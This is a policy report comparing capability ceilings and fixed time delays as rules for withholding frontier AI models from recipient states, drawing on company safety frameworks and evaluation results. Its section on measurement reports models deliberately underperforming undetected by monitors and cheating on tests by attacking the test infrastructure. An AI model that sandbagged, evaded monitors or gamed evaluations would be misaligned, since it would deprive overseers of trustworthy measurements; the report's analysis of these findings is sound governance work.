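# Capability ceilings and time delays as rules for withholding frontier AI models from recipient states

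## The bargain and the three ways of withholding models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few states host the companies that build such models. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), these companies were mainly in the United States and China at the start of 2025, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. Other states can buy access from abroad, pay for their own programme, or do without.

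Researchers have suggested turning that choice into a bargain between states. One state, the recipient, promises not to develop frontier models. In return, the supplier state, whose companies or laboratories build such models, promises to let the recipient use them on stated terms. This promise is the access guarantee. A supplier would almost certainly not promise access to everything, so the two states would have to agree on what it may withhold and under what rule.

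### The exchange

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues sketched an early version of the bargain, in which a partnership of governments and companies would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it. They speculated that access to the partnership's safe technology could reward countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also lists shared AI technology among the incentives that could persuade states that are not at the forefront of AI development to join.

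Dennis and colleagues come closest to describing the full exchange. A state that fears losing a race to deploy powerful AI has a reason to take more risk than is good for anyone. If the leading states credibly promise it a share of the benefits, losing the race is less bad for it. It may then do better by cutting its own AI investment and using the shared technology than by staying in a race it could well lose. The report compares such a deal to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain the dangers. The deal could also backfire, because sharing some technologies narrows the gap between the leader and a lagging state, which may then enter a race it would otherwise have avoided because its odds have improved. The supplier therefore needs some way to check that the recipient has really stopped racing.

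The bargain differs from a general pause because, under an access guarantee, only the recipient stops building models while the supplier continues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a general pause, which no state has adopted. It would stop its members from creating more capable general models but still allow safe narrow ones.

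How attractive the bargain is to a recipient depends on how bad its alternatives are. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies face a dilemma. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, they become dependent on a frontier state, which could exploit that dependence by, among other things, selectively withholding frontier capabilities. If they don't, they risk falling behind economically and militarily. An access guarantee leaves the dependence in place but sets terms for it. The paper favors a third option, in which these economies pool their resources and build AI together, but a recipient state would give up that option by accepting the bargain.

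### Why a supplier holds something back

Misuse is the most familiar reason to withhold a model. An AI model that speeds up drug discovery may also help someone make a biological weapon, and one that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. Dennis and colleagues point out that wider access increases the number of people who could do such things, and that the harm would cross borders. The supplier could itself be harmed by a model it exported.

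Another concern is proliferation, the spread of the ability to build dangerous models as opposed to the ability to use them. A user with no access to a model's internals can still collect its answers and train a weaker model on them, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers might struggle to protect widely deployed models from such imitation. They also cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching any fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. If that trend continues, withholding models will do little more than delay proliferation.

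The remaining reason to withhold models is to keep an advantage over other states. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes frontier models, along with chips and infrastructure, as new instruments of American influence. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, expect national security agencies to press for tighter limits as models gain cyber and military capabilities, at least if progress is fast and the American lead is large. Dennis and colleagues conclude that sharing will be most contentious when AI has the most strategic importance.

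These motives point towards different rules. A model that can help with a biological weapon can still do so two years later, unless defences have improved, so a supplier that worries about misuse has reason to withhold by capability. An old model gives less advantage over rivals once the supplier has built something better, so a supplier that mainly wants to stay ahead has reason to withhold by age. The recipient cannot easily tell which motive the supplier has. Dennis and colleagues observe that even well-intentioned safety restrictions can consolidate power in a few hands, and they cite the lasting resentment over the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

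### What the promise is worth

Most states already have access to frontier models and have given up nothing for it. In January 2025, OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT, by Dennis and colleagues' count. An access guarantee therefore has to offer more than the market does, either better models or assurance that the supply will continue when the supplier has a reason to stop it.

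Winter-Levy and colleagues supply a useful measure for the first of these. They call the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Write *F* for the capability of the best model in the supplier state, *G* for the best model that the guarantee lets the recipient use, and *O* for the best model that the recipient could obtain without any guarantee. The frontier premium is *F − O*. The capability gap, which is what the supplier holds back, is *F − G*. What the guarantee adds is *G − O*, and this equals the premium minus the gap:

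*G − O = (F − O) − (F − G)*

If the supplier holds back more than the premium, the recipient has given up its programme in exchange for worse models than it could have had anyway.

Rough figures show how easily this could happen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) uses a figure of about seven months for the American lead over China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese laboratories are now the world's default source of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On those figures, models delivered a year late under an American guarantee would trail the best Chinese systems. The comparison is crude, because not every leading Chinese model need be open-weight, and some governments will not want to rely on Chinese models for security reasons or because of content rules. But it gives an approximate limit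 on how much a supplier can withhold before the offer becomes worthless.

*O* also depends on the recipient and on the supplier's own conduct. If a state could have built a strong model alone or with partners, *O* includes that model, so the guarantee has to be better than that model. A supplier can also make its offer look better by making the recipient's alternatives worse. Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state can do this by putting new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to ease them in exchange for an agreement that mostly preserves its lead.

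### Access through an interface and possession of the weights

A state can use a foreign model in two ways. It can send requests to a model that runs on computers the supplier controls, through a chat application or a programming interface (API) that connects the model to the state's own software. Or it can hold a copy of the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and run them on its own machines.

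Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break any access decision into what the developer shares, how people may interact with it, and who those people are. A model's risk can range from modest to serious depending on the combination. Once a developer makes weights downloadable, nobody can retract them, and decision-makers can no longer see who uses them or for what. A supplier that provides access through an interface can still filter answers, check accounts and monitor for misuse. Dennis and colleagues call this structured access. Kembery and colleagues add that limits on how people may adapt a model can be too cautious, ruling out valuable uses without reducing risk much, for example in languages that the developer has neglected.

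From here on, access means access through an interface. The supplier can then withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than tests suggested. It can also set rules about permitted uses, whereas a state that holds the weights can run them for any purpose. But the recipient risks being cut off suddenly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts one such case, in which a US export-control directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

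### Three rules for holding back

A supplier that wants to limit what it shares can vary many terms separately. It can offer narrow models built for healthcare or logistics instead of general ones, or models one to three generations behind its best. It can filter outputs or train a model to refuse certain requests, and it can monitor usage in real time or audit it occasionally. It can also slow the service or cap the number of copies that run in parallel. Most of these terms could accompany any agreement. The supplier chooses a rule for withholding models by deciding whether to sort them by capability, age or use.

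**Capability ceiling.** The supplier withholds any model above a dangerous-capability threshold, which is a defined level of ability to help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Models below the threshold are available immediately, and models above it do not become available just because they have aged. AI companies already define such thresholds in their own safety frameworks. At the level of states, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, fits this idea. It places preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities alongside redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills, which implies that even a scheme meant for sharing should withhold some capabilities.

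Under a **fixed delay**, the supplier delivers every model a set time after its release at home, whatever the model can do. Films are often released this way, first in cinemas and later for home viewing. A similar rule offers a model some generations behind the best, but generations arrive at irregular intervals, and a company can decide what to call a generation. A delay set in months avoids disputes over what counts as one.

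This report counts the delay from general release in the supplier state, meaning the day on which ordinary customers there can use the model. The choice of starting point affects how long recipients wait. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview through a special programme, which the policy institute ORF Middle East reads as a move towards distribution mediated by the state. Axios reported that by July Anthropic was continuing work that it had said would bring access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A delay counted from the announcement would already have been running by then, while one counted from general release would not have started. Counting from general release also gives a natural zero point. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* sets out a demand for "commercial access parity", under which any model on sale in the American market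 is also on sale in the partner country, which amounts to a delay of zero. The weakness of this starting point is that a supplier has no obligation to provide a model to recipients if it never releases the model generally.

**Domain-differentiated access.** The supplier sets different terms for different uses, such as full access for health research and restricted access for cyber operations. It can do this by supplying narrow models or filtering answers. Dennis and colleagues are lukewarm about the general idea of sharing AI without the capabilities most relevant to national security. They think it could be hard to do in practice and that the remaining capabilities might be of limited benefit.

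Proposals sometimes mix these rules. The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories that accept legal protection for cooperating on security to release open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The schedule is a time rule and the evaluation is a capability rule, and the two can conflict when a model is due for release but fails the evaluation.

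### Four criteria

Four questions allow a comparison of the rules.

- **Predictability:** can both sides foresee what the supplier will deliver, and when?
- **Safety value:** what harm does the rule prevent, and what harm does it only postpone?
- **Verifiability:** can each side check that the other is keeping its part of the agreement?
- **Acceptance:** would a state give up its own frontier programme for this?

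Finke uses similar criteria to assess conditions for loosening an international limit on AI development. He asks whether a condition reflects the actual risk, whether the parties can verify it, whether it preserves their sovereignty, and whether it has a successful precedent. Accuracy about risk corresponds roughly to safety value, and sovereignty is a large part of acceptance. His list omits predictability, which a recipient that must plan hospitals or an industrial policy around a foreign service would surely add.

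He also finds that the criteria conflict. A fixed time limit is trivially easy to verify and has good precedent, but it runs out whether or not the danger has passed. A condition tied to actual safety would track the danger better, but the parties could argue indefinitely about whether they had met it. The choice between a fixed delay and a capability ceiling involves the same trade-off. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, because he assumes the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A recipient that joins mainly for the economic benefit would probably rank them differently.

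### What stands in for evidence

No treaty of this kind appears to exist, so nobody can observe how a recipient state behaves under a ceiling or a delay. Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency.

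The substitutes are proposals, the releases and export restrictions of 2025 and 2026, and older controls on dangerous technology. Release dates and withdrawals of access are direct evidence on predictability, because they show what a recipient would have received, and when, under a given rule. Older treaties offer some evidence on inspection and resentment, but less on rules that must keep up with changing technology. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. There is least evidence on acceptance, because no government has yet had to decide whether to close a frontier programme in exchange for someone else's models.

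## How a capability ceiling works

Under a capability ceiling, the supplier must decide whether each new model is too dangerous to share. AI companies already make a similar decision before each major release. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Most practical experience with dangerous-capability thresholds comes from applying such frameworks.

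A supplier state would go through much the same steps. It would choose the domains in which it fears severe harm and set a threshold for each. It would then test every new model, decide what to do when the results are unclear, and withhold any model that exceeds a threshold. It would have to test a model again if the model or the tools around it changed.

### Choosing the domains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI adds a domain only if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be harm that people could not have caused with the tools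 of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

These conditions leave some dangers out. OpenAI doesn't set a threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study that risk without classified information. A government has such information, so a supplier state could reasonably list more dangers than a company does. It could also set a lower bar for severity, which would withhold more models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, finds that American state bills define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure and violated rights.

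A supplier worried about proliferation would also want a ceiling on AI research ability. A model that is good at AI research does no direct harm, but the recipient has promised to stop building frontier models, and such a model could help it start again. OpenAI's lower threshold for this ability describes a model as useful as giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career research engineer. A ceiling at that level would also withhold engineering ability that a recipient's software industry would badly want.

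### Writing the threshold

Company thresholds describe what a model could help someone do. The table summarizes OpenAI's thresholds dated April 2025 and Anthropic's dated July 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a web summary of Anthropic's assessments, matches the company's shorthand labels CB-1 and CB-2 to the two chemical and biological thresholds.

| Domain and company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
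|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, OpenAI | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Chemical and biological, Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: substitutes for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a novel catastrophic weapon |
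| Cyber, OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

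Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation.

Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many" leave much to judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrows CB-2 with footnotes. The well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the scarce specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapons are those that could match or exceed the consequences of COVID-19. Even so, Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to track the danger better. A company can do that on its own, but in an agreement between states, either the recipient must consent to each revision, which could be slow, or the supplier may change the threshold alone, and then the recipient doesn't really know what it has been promised.

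For a recipient, the choice of baseline may matter as much as the description of the weapon. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model stays above the line even after equally helpful models have become easy to find. If the baseline moved, the same model would eventually drop below the line, because it would no longer add much to what people can get elsewhere.

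The line could instead be defined by a number. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A number is easier to write into a treaty than "meaningful assistance", but perplexity has no direct connection to weapons. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from a Greek trade outlet, OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

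### A trigger for safeguards is not a bar on delivery

Companies use their thresholds mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm before deploying a model rated High, and while developing one rated Critical. If the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI may release the model, whereas a ceiling would withhold it from the recipient regardless of safeguards.

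GPT-6 Astra shows the difference between these two uses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that the model was the first to reach the Critical level in cyber. Two days later the company released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable broadly deployed model so far, with the most advanced cyber functions limited to selected testers at first. A supplier that used OpenAI's Critical threshold as its ceiling would have withheld Astra from recipient states entirely, even for uses unrelated to hacking.

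A ceiling at the High level would have taken effect much earlier. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, a High rating for biological risk. A recipient under that ceiling would have lost access to at least some leading models from then on, and the capability gap would have widened with each new release. A treaty therefore can't simply copy a company's threshold, because the company chose it as the point at which to start taking precautions. It might well have chosen a different one if crossing it meant losing the product.

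OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company could still release that model once its safeguards improved, whereas under a strict ceiling, better safeguards would not affect whether a model could be released.

Governments have barred access outright. According to CSIS, the American directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend two models, blocked access by people who were not US citizens. It applied despite the models' safeguards. This is closer to a capability ceiling than anything in the companies' frameworks, although it was a sudden order rather than a rule that other states had agreed to.

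A softer ceiling could account for safeguards by measuring how much dangerous help a user can get through the interface after filters and refusals. This makes some sense here because the supplier keeps control of the model. But safeguards can fail. In OpenAI's tests with attempts to trick the model into giving disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other layers behind those refusals, such as classifiers that look for abuse. A recipient state that chose to bypass the safeguards would also be more capable than an ordinary customer. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations include stronger protection above CB-2, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around it reliably.

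### How firm the measurements are

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are inconclusive, it can order further work such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools, because a skilled attacker would try to get as close to that setup as possible. OpenAI still treats each result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model.

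*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the aim of not underestimating a model among the features that company policies share. Companies don't always succeed. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that some of its early evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low, but a tester who forgets such a technique could clear a model that should have failed.

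A model may also distort the results by underperforming on purpose. Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it when OpenAI instructed it to, so a supplier that relies on such monitors cannot treat a low score as proof of low ability. The test was adversarial, and OpenAI reports that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

Three results from 2026 show how much uncertainty remains even when nobody has made an obvious mistake.

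The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model had to complete a 32-step attack. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. Based on these results, a ceiling that withheld any model able to complete the attack at least half the time would allow the earlier checkpoint and block the later one, although both carry the same name. A supplier would therefore have to specify which checkpoint it had cleared. It would also need to run more attempts when a model scored near the threshold, because a model that truly succeeds half the time will still succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time.

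METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol raise a different problem because they depend on how METR scored cheating. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours under one scoring rule and over 270 hours under another. Cheating was common in OpenAI's simulated tests, which placed tempting things to attack around very hard tasks and left off the usual safeguards. The model targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs. A ceiling at 40 hours, about one working week, would admit the model under one scoring rule and exclude it under the other. More testing would not settle this, so the two states would have to agree in advance whether a model that reaches the goal by breaking the rules has shown the capability. For cyberattacks, there is a fair case that it has.

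In biology, the most direct evidence comes from a trial of mid-2025 models with 153 novices. Of those with model help, 5.2% (about four of 77) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five of 76) of those without. This is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't strong evidence of safety either. A rough 95% interval for the effect of model help runs from minus 9 to plus 6 percentage points, so the trial cannot rule out that help nearly doubled the success rate. A supplier that set its ceiling using quick written tests would have reached a different conclusion. When it introduced the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, however. Anthropic supported a laboratory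 trial to get better evidence but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available before the trial was finished.

### Deciding when the tests are inconclusive

Anthropic found it harder than it expected to tell whether a model had crossed a preset threshold, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". When it could not tell, it applied the stricter safeguards. A supplier state should expect to face the same uncertainty often.

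OpenAI has also acted before it was sure that a model had reached a given capability level. In December 2025 it said in a company report covered by Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cyber. It had some reason to, since scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for a later model in November. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cyber. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused some internal work on the model. It firmly designated Astra as Critical 25 days later, after experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combine them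 into working attacks.

These early designations had milder consequences than a ceiling would. A company that wrongly treats a model as dangerous has to add filters and annoy some customers, but a supplier that makes the same mistake under a ceiling deprives a whole state of the model. The recipient will object, and it may suspect that "we cannot rule it out" is an excuse for keeping an advantage. Anthropic faced a mild form of this problem, because its uncertainty about whether models had crossed the threshold gave it a weak case for persuading others to act.

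The agreement therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Under "deliver unless shown to be dangerous", the supplier would have had to share Astra during those 25 days in August, assuming it was otherwise ready for release. Under "withhold unless shown to be safe", the recipient might never receive a model with extensive knowledge of biology, because nobody can currently show that such a model is safe. If test results are usually ambiguous, this clause will decide more cases than the wording of the threshold.

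It also matters who decides. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how confident the company must be. A recipient would have the same complaint about a treaty that didn't state a standard of evidence, even if the recipient had some right to inspect the withheld model.

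### What errors cost

An example with invented figures shows how testing errors accumulate. Suppose ten dangerous models are tested each year, and the tests have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one wrong clearance within a year. Over two years, that chance rises to about 64%.

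The 40% estimate assumes that errors are independent. If testers overlook the same technique every time, errors will cluster. The chance of at least one error in a given year may then be lower than 40%, but a bad year could bring several. The average remains half a model per year.

The supplier can reduce this risk by setting a stricter line, but it will then withhold more harmless models. Suppose that 20 harmless models also arrive each year and that every model has a single danger score. The scores of harmless and dangerous models follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. Because the curves overlap, no line separates the two groups perfectly.

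| Illustrative policy | Chance of clearing a given dangerous model | Chance of at least one such error per year | Harmless models withheld, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | 5% | 40% | about 4 |
| Stricter line, same test | 1% | 10% | about 9 |
| Stricter line, better test (centres 3.5 apart) | 1% | 10% | about 2 |

If the supplier keeps the same test, cutting the yearly risk from 40% to 10% means withholding about five more harmless models from the recipient. A better test would let the supplier reach 10% while withholding fewer harmless models than it did at 40% with the old test. Both sides therefore have a reason to pay for better tests, even if they disagree about other things. But better tests may not arrive in time, since Anthropic has had trials finish after stronger models had appeared.

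### Withholding, and testing again

A simple ceiling withholds the whole model if it tests above the line. If Astra's cyber capabilities are too dangerous, the recipient can't use it for medicine either. The supplier may be able to reduce this loss by training a smaller or narrower version that tests below the line, but it would have to test that version separately.

A cleared model may need to be assessed again. OpenAI reopens its assessment when it significantly changes how people can use a model, for instance by enabling fine-tuning (further training by the customer) or releasing the weights, and when a minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It also watches for new techniques that could make older models more capable. A model that was safe to deliver in January could therefore exceed the ceiling in June without any change to its weights, because someone has built better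 software around it.

The supplier can then withdraw the model through the interface, which is awkward for a recipient that has built public services on it. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, recommend that developers commit in advance to the conditions under which they will grant or revoke access for particular groups. They argue that governments and industries that rely on AI will need to know what access to expect, and warn that revoking it carelessly could harm users. Their proposal concerns companies, but a ceiling between states would also need rules set in advance: a list of events that trigger a retest, a deadline for the result, and, unless the danger is urgent, a period for moving services to another model.

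### Why danger may not expire

The main argument for a ceiling is that some harms do not become acceptable as a model ages. A model's instructions for making a pathogen stay accurate, and the existence of a better model does not reduce the number of people who would misuse them. If the supplier had good reason to withhold the model at first, that reason still holds years later unless something outside the model has changed.

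People can reasonably disagree about the part after "unless". Defences do improve. Governments may stockpile vaccines, laboratories may screen orders for dangerous genetic material more carefully, and software companies may fix the flaws that a model can find. Someone who favours a fixed delay has to believe that enough of this will happen during the delay, while someone who favours a ceiling thinks that it might not, or that nobody can know in advance when it will.

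The argument is more convincing in some domains than in others. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber refers to hardened real-world systems, and those systems change. During its evaluation, Astra used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. If defenders keep reporting and fixing such flaws on a large scale, an old model will find fewer openings and could drop below the threshold without any change to the model. These fixes won't help much with old machines that nobody updates.

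OpenAI's framework notes that few societal safeguards exist against a novel biological agent as severe as the worst known ones. Software can be patched, but a vaccine takes time to develop and distribute, and it protects only against particular agents. The argument that a dangerous capability stays dangerous is therefore considerably stronger for pathogens than for software flaws. For AI research, the strength of that argument depends on whether the supplier mainly wants to stay ahead or to keep the recipient from restarting its programme.

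### Objections and replies

The results above make it hard to deny that a ceiling may be set in the wrong place. Defenders can reply that even a ceiling that misses one in twenty dangerous models prevents more harm than a fixed delay, which eventually releases all of them. This assumes that recipients can't get equivalent models elsewhere, for instance as open weights. The supplier can also withdraw a model it cleared by mistake, although it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. These arguments are strong where a ceiling misses dangerous models, but they do little for recipients denied harmless ones, so a ceiling would be hard to defend without a way to appeal and have models retested.

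Another objection is that models just below the ceiling, used in combination or at scale, can still do much of what the ceiling is meant to prevent. Suppose the ceiling bars models that can complete an attack without human help. A model that needs a person at two of 32 steps would be permitted, and a group with a few skilled people could run many copies of it at once. Users could also divide a forbidden project among several permitted models. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber partly addresses this kind of scaling, since it concerns bottlenecks and the volume of attacks. Suppliers can respond by testing models together with their tools and human helpers, and by limiting how many copies run in parallel. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, because some level of capability will always be just below the ceiling. A ceiling is better suited to preventing a particular catastrophic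 act than to limiting a state's total cyber or military strength.

A ceiling also withholds help from defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would stop some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. A full ceiling would stop more of it. The recipient's hospitals and banks would face attackers who might have obtained strong models anyway, while their own security staff worked with weaker ones. Supporters of a ceiling can answer that the supplier could find and report flaws for the recipient. This may be enough for widely used software, but for a system that only the recipient uses, the supplier would need access to its code or networks, which a government may be unwilling to give.

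## How a fixed delay works

Under a fixed delay, the supplier only has to know when a model went on general release, so it never has to decide whether the model is dangerous.

When a company in the supplier state releases a new model to ordinary customers, the supplier records the version and date. After an agreed interval, such as six months, the supplier gives the recipient access, regardless of the model's capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, so under a six-month delay a recipient would get it on January 9, 2027. Until then, the recipient would keep receiving older models, each six months after its release. How far the recipient lags in capability depends on how much frontier models improve in six months.

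Even this rule needs careful drafting. Companies update models without renaming them, so the agreement has to say whether an update starts a new delay. They also retire old models, so under a long delay the supplier might have to keep running a model for the recipient after its own customers had switched to newer ones. The two states would also have to agree on what happens if a company withdraws a model at home during the delay.

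The delay protects people only if someone uses the time, for example to repair software, build up medical defences or watch how people misuse the model. Counting the delay from general release makes misuse easier to observe, because the supplier's own customers will have spent months testing the safeguards before anyone in the recipient state gets an account. But criminals in the supplier state can also try to misuse the model from the first day, so the delay holds back only users in the recipient state.

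### Adaptation buffers

The theory behind a fixed delay starts from how AI capabilities spread. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the developers with the largest budgets use the same savings to reach higher levels. Large developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later.

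Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Policies aimed at a fixed level get harder to enforce every year because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

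A capability ceiling restricts a fixed level of capability, while a fixed delay moves with the frontier. Toner's argument therefore favours a delay in the long run, although she was writing about terrorists and openly available models and did not propose delays between states. She supports limited efforts to delay when a capability becomes widely available, and sees value in the months or years that usually pass before open equivalents appear. But she opposes trying to prevent the spread indefinitely.

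Toner also suggests how to use the time. For cyberattacks, governments could help operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, and developers could build the best models into defensive software before attackers get similar ones. For biology, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and investing in broad-spectrum antivirals and disease monitoring. She cautions that she is not an expert in either field and means these only as a sketch. Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this kind of work adaptation, meaning steps that reduce the harm from a capability after it has spread, and present it as a complement to controls on the capabilities themselves.

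If testers can forecast that the next generation of models will help novices with known pathogens, the buffer can also start before any such model exists. Governments would then have more time to prepare defences without making the recipient wait longer.

Toner doesn't claim the buffer will always be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new threats might arrive within a few years. She also excludes the danger of people losing control of AI systems, because societies have no experience of adapting to that. A delay would do little to reassure a supplier worried about this danger.

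### When a delay is long enough

A delay removes a danger only if it lasts longer than the defences take to build. If *D* is the delay and *T* is the time defenders need, both in months from general release, the simplest condition is *D > T*.

Two complications matter in practice. Selected defenders may get the model some time before general release, which gives them a head start of *h* months. And someone else may publish an equally capable open-weight model *L* months after general release, at which point people in the recipient state can use that one instead. The protected period then ends at whichever comes first, the delivery or the open-weight equivalent:

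*h + min(D, L) > T*

Suppose there is no head start and the open-weight equivalent arrives after eight months. A six-month delay then gives defenders six months, while a one-year or two-year delay gives them eight.

For software, *T* includes the time to find a flaw, confirm it, report it, write a patch and get users to install it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its programme for giving defenders early access, states that serious flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Two weeks plus 45 days is about two months, which fits easily within a six-month delay. However, the two-week average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and including them would raise it.

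Medical defences take longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about eleven months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Defenders can use a new model to find the same software flaws that an attacker would look for, but even a longer delay wouldn't let them develop a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has designed yet. They can't start work on that vaccine until the outbreak begins, and before then they can only make general preparations of the kind Toner lists. A government seems unlikely to complete many of those in six months.

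Nobody can patch against a model's ability to speed up AI research. A delay preserves the supplier's lead, but an old model may still help the recipient restart a frontier programme.

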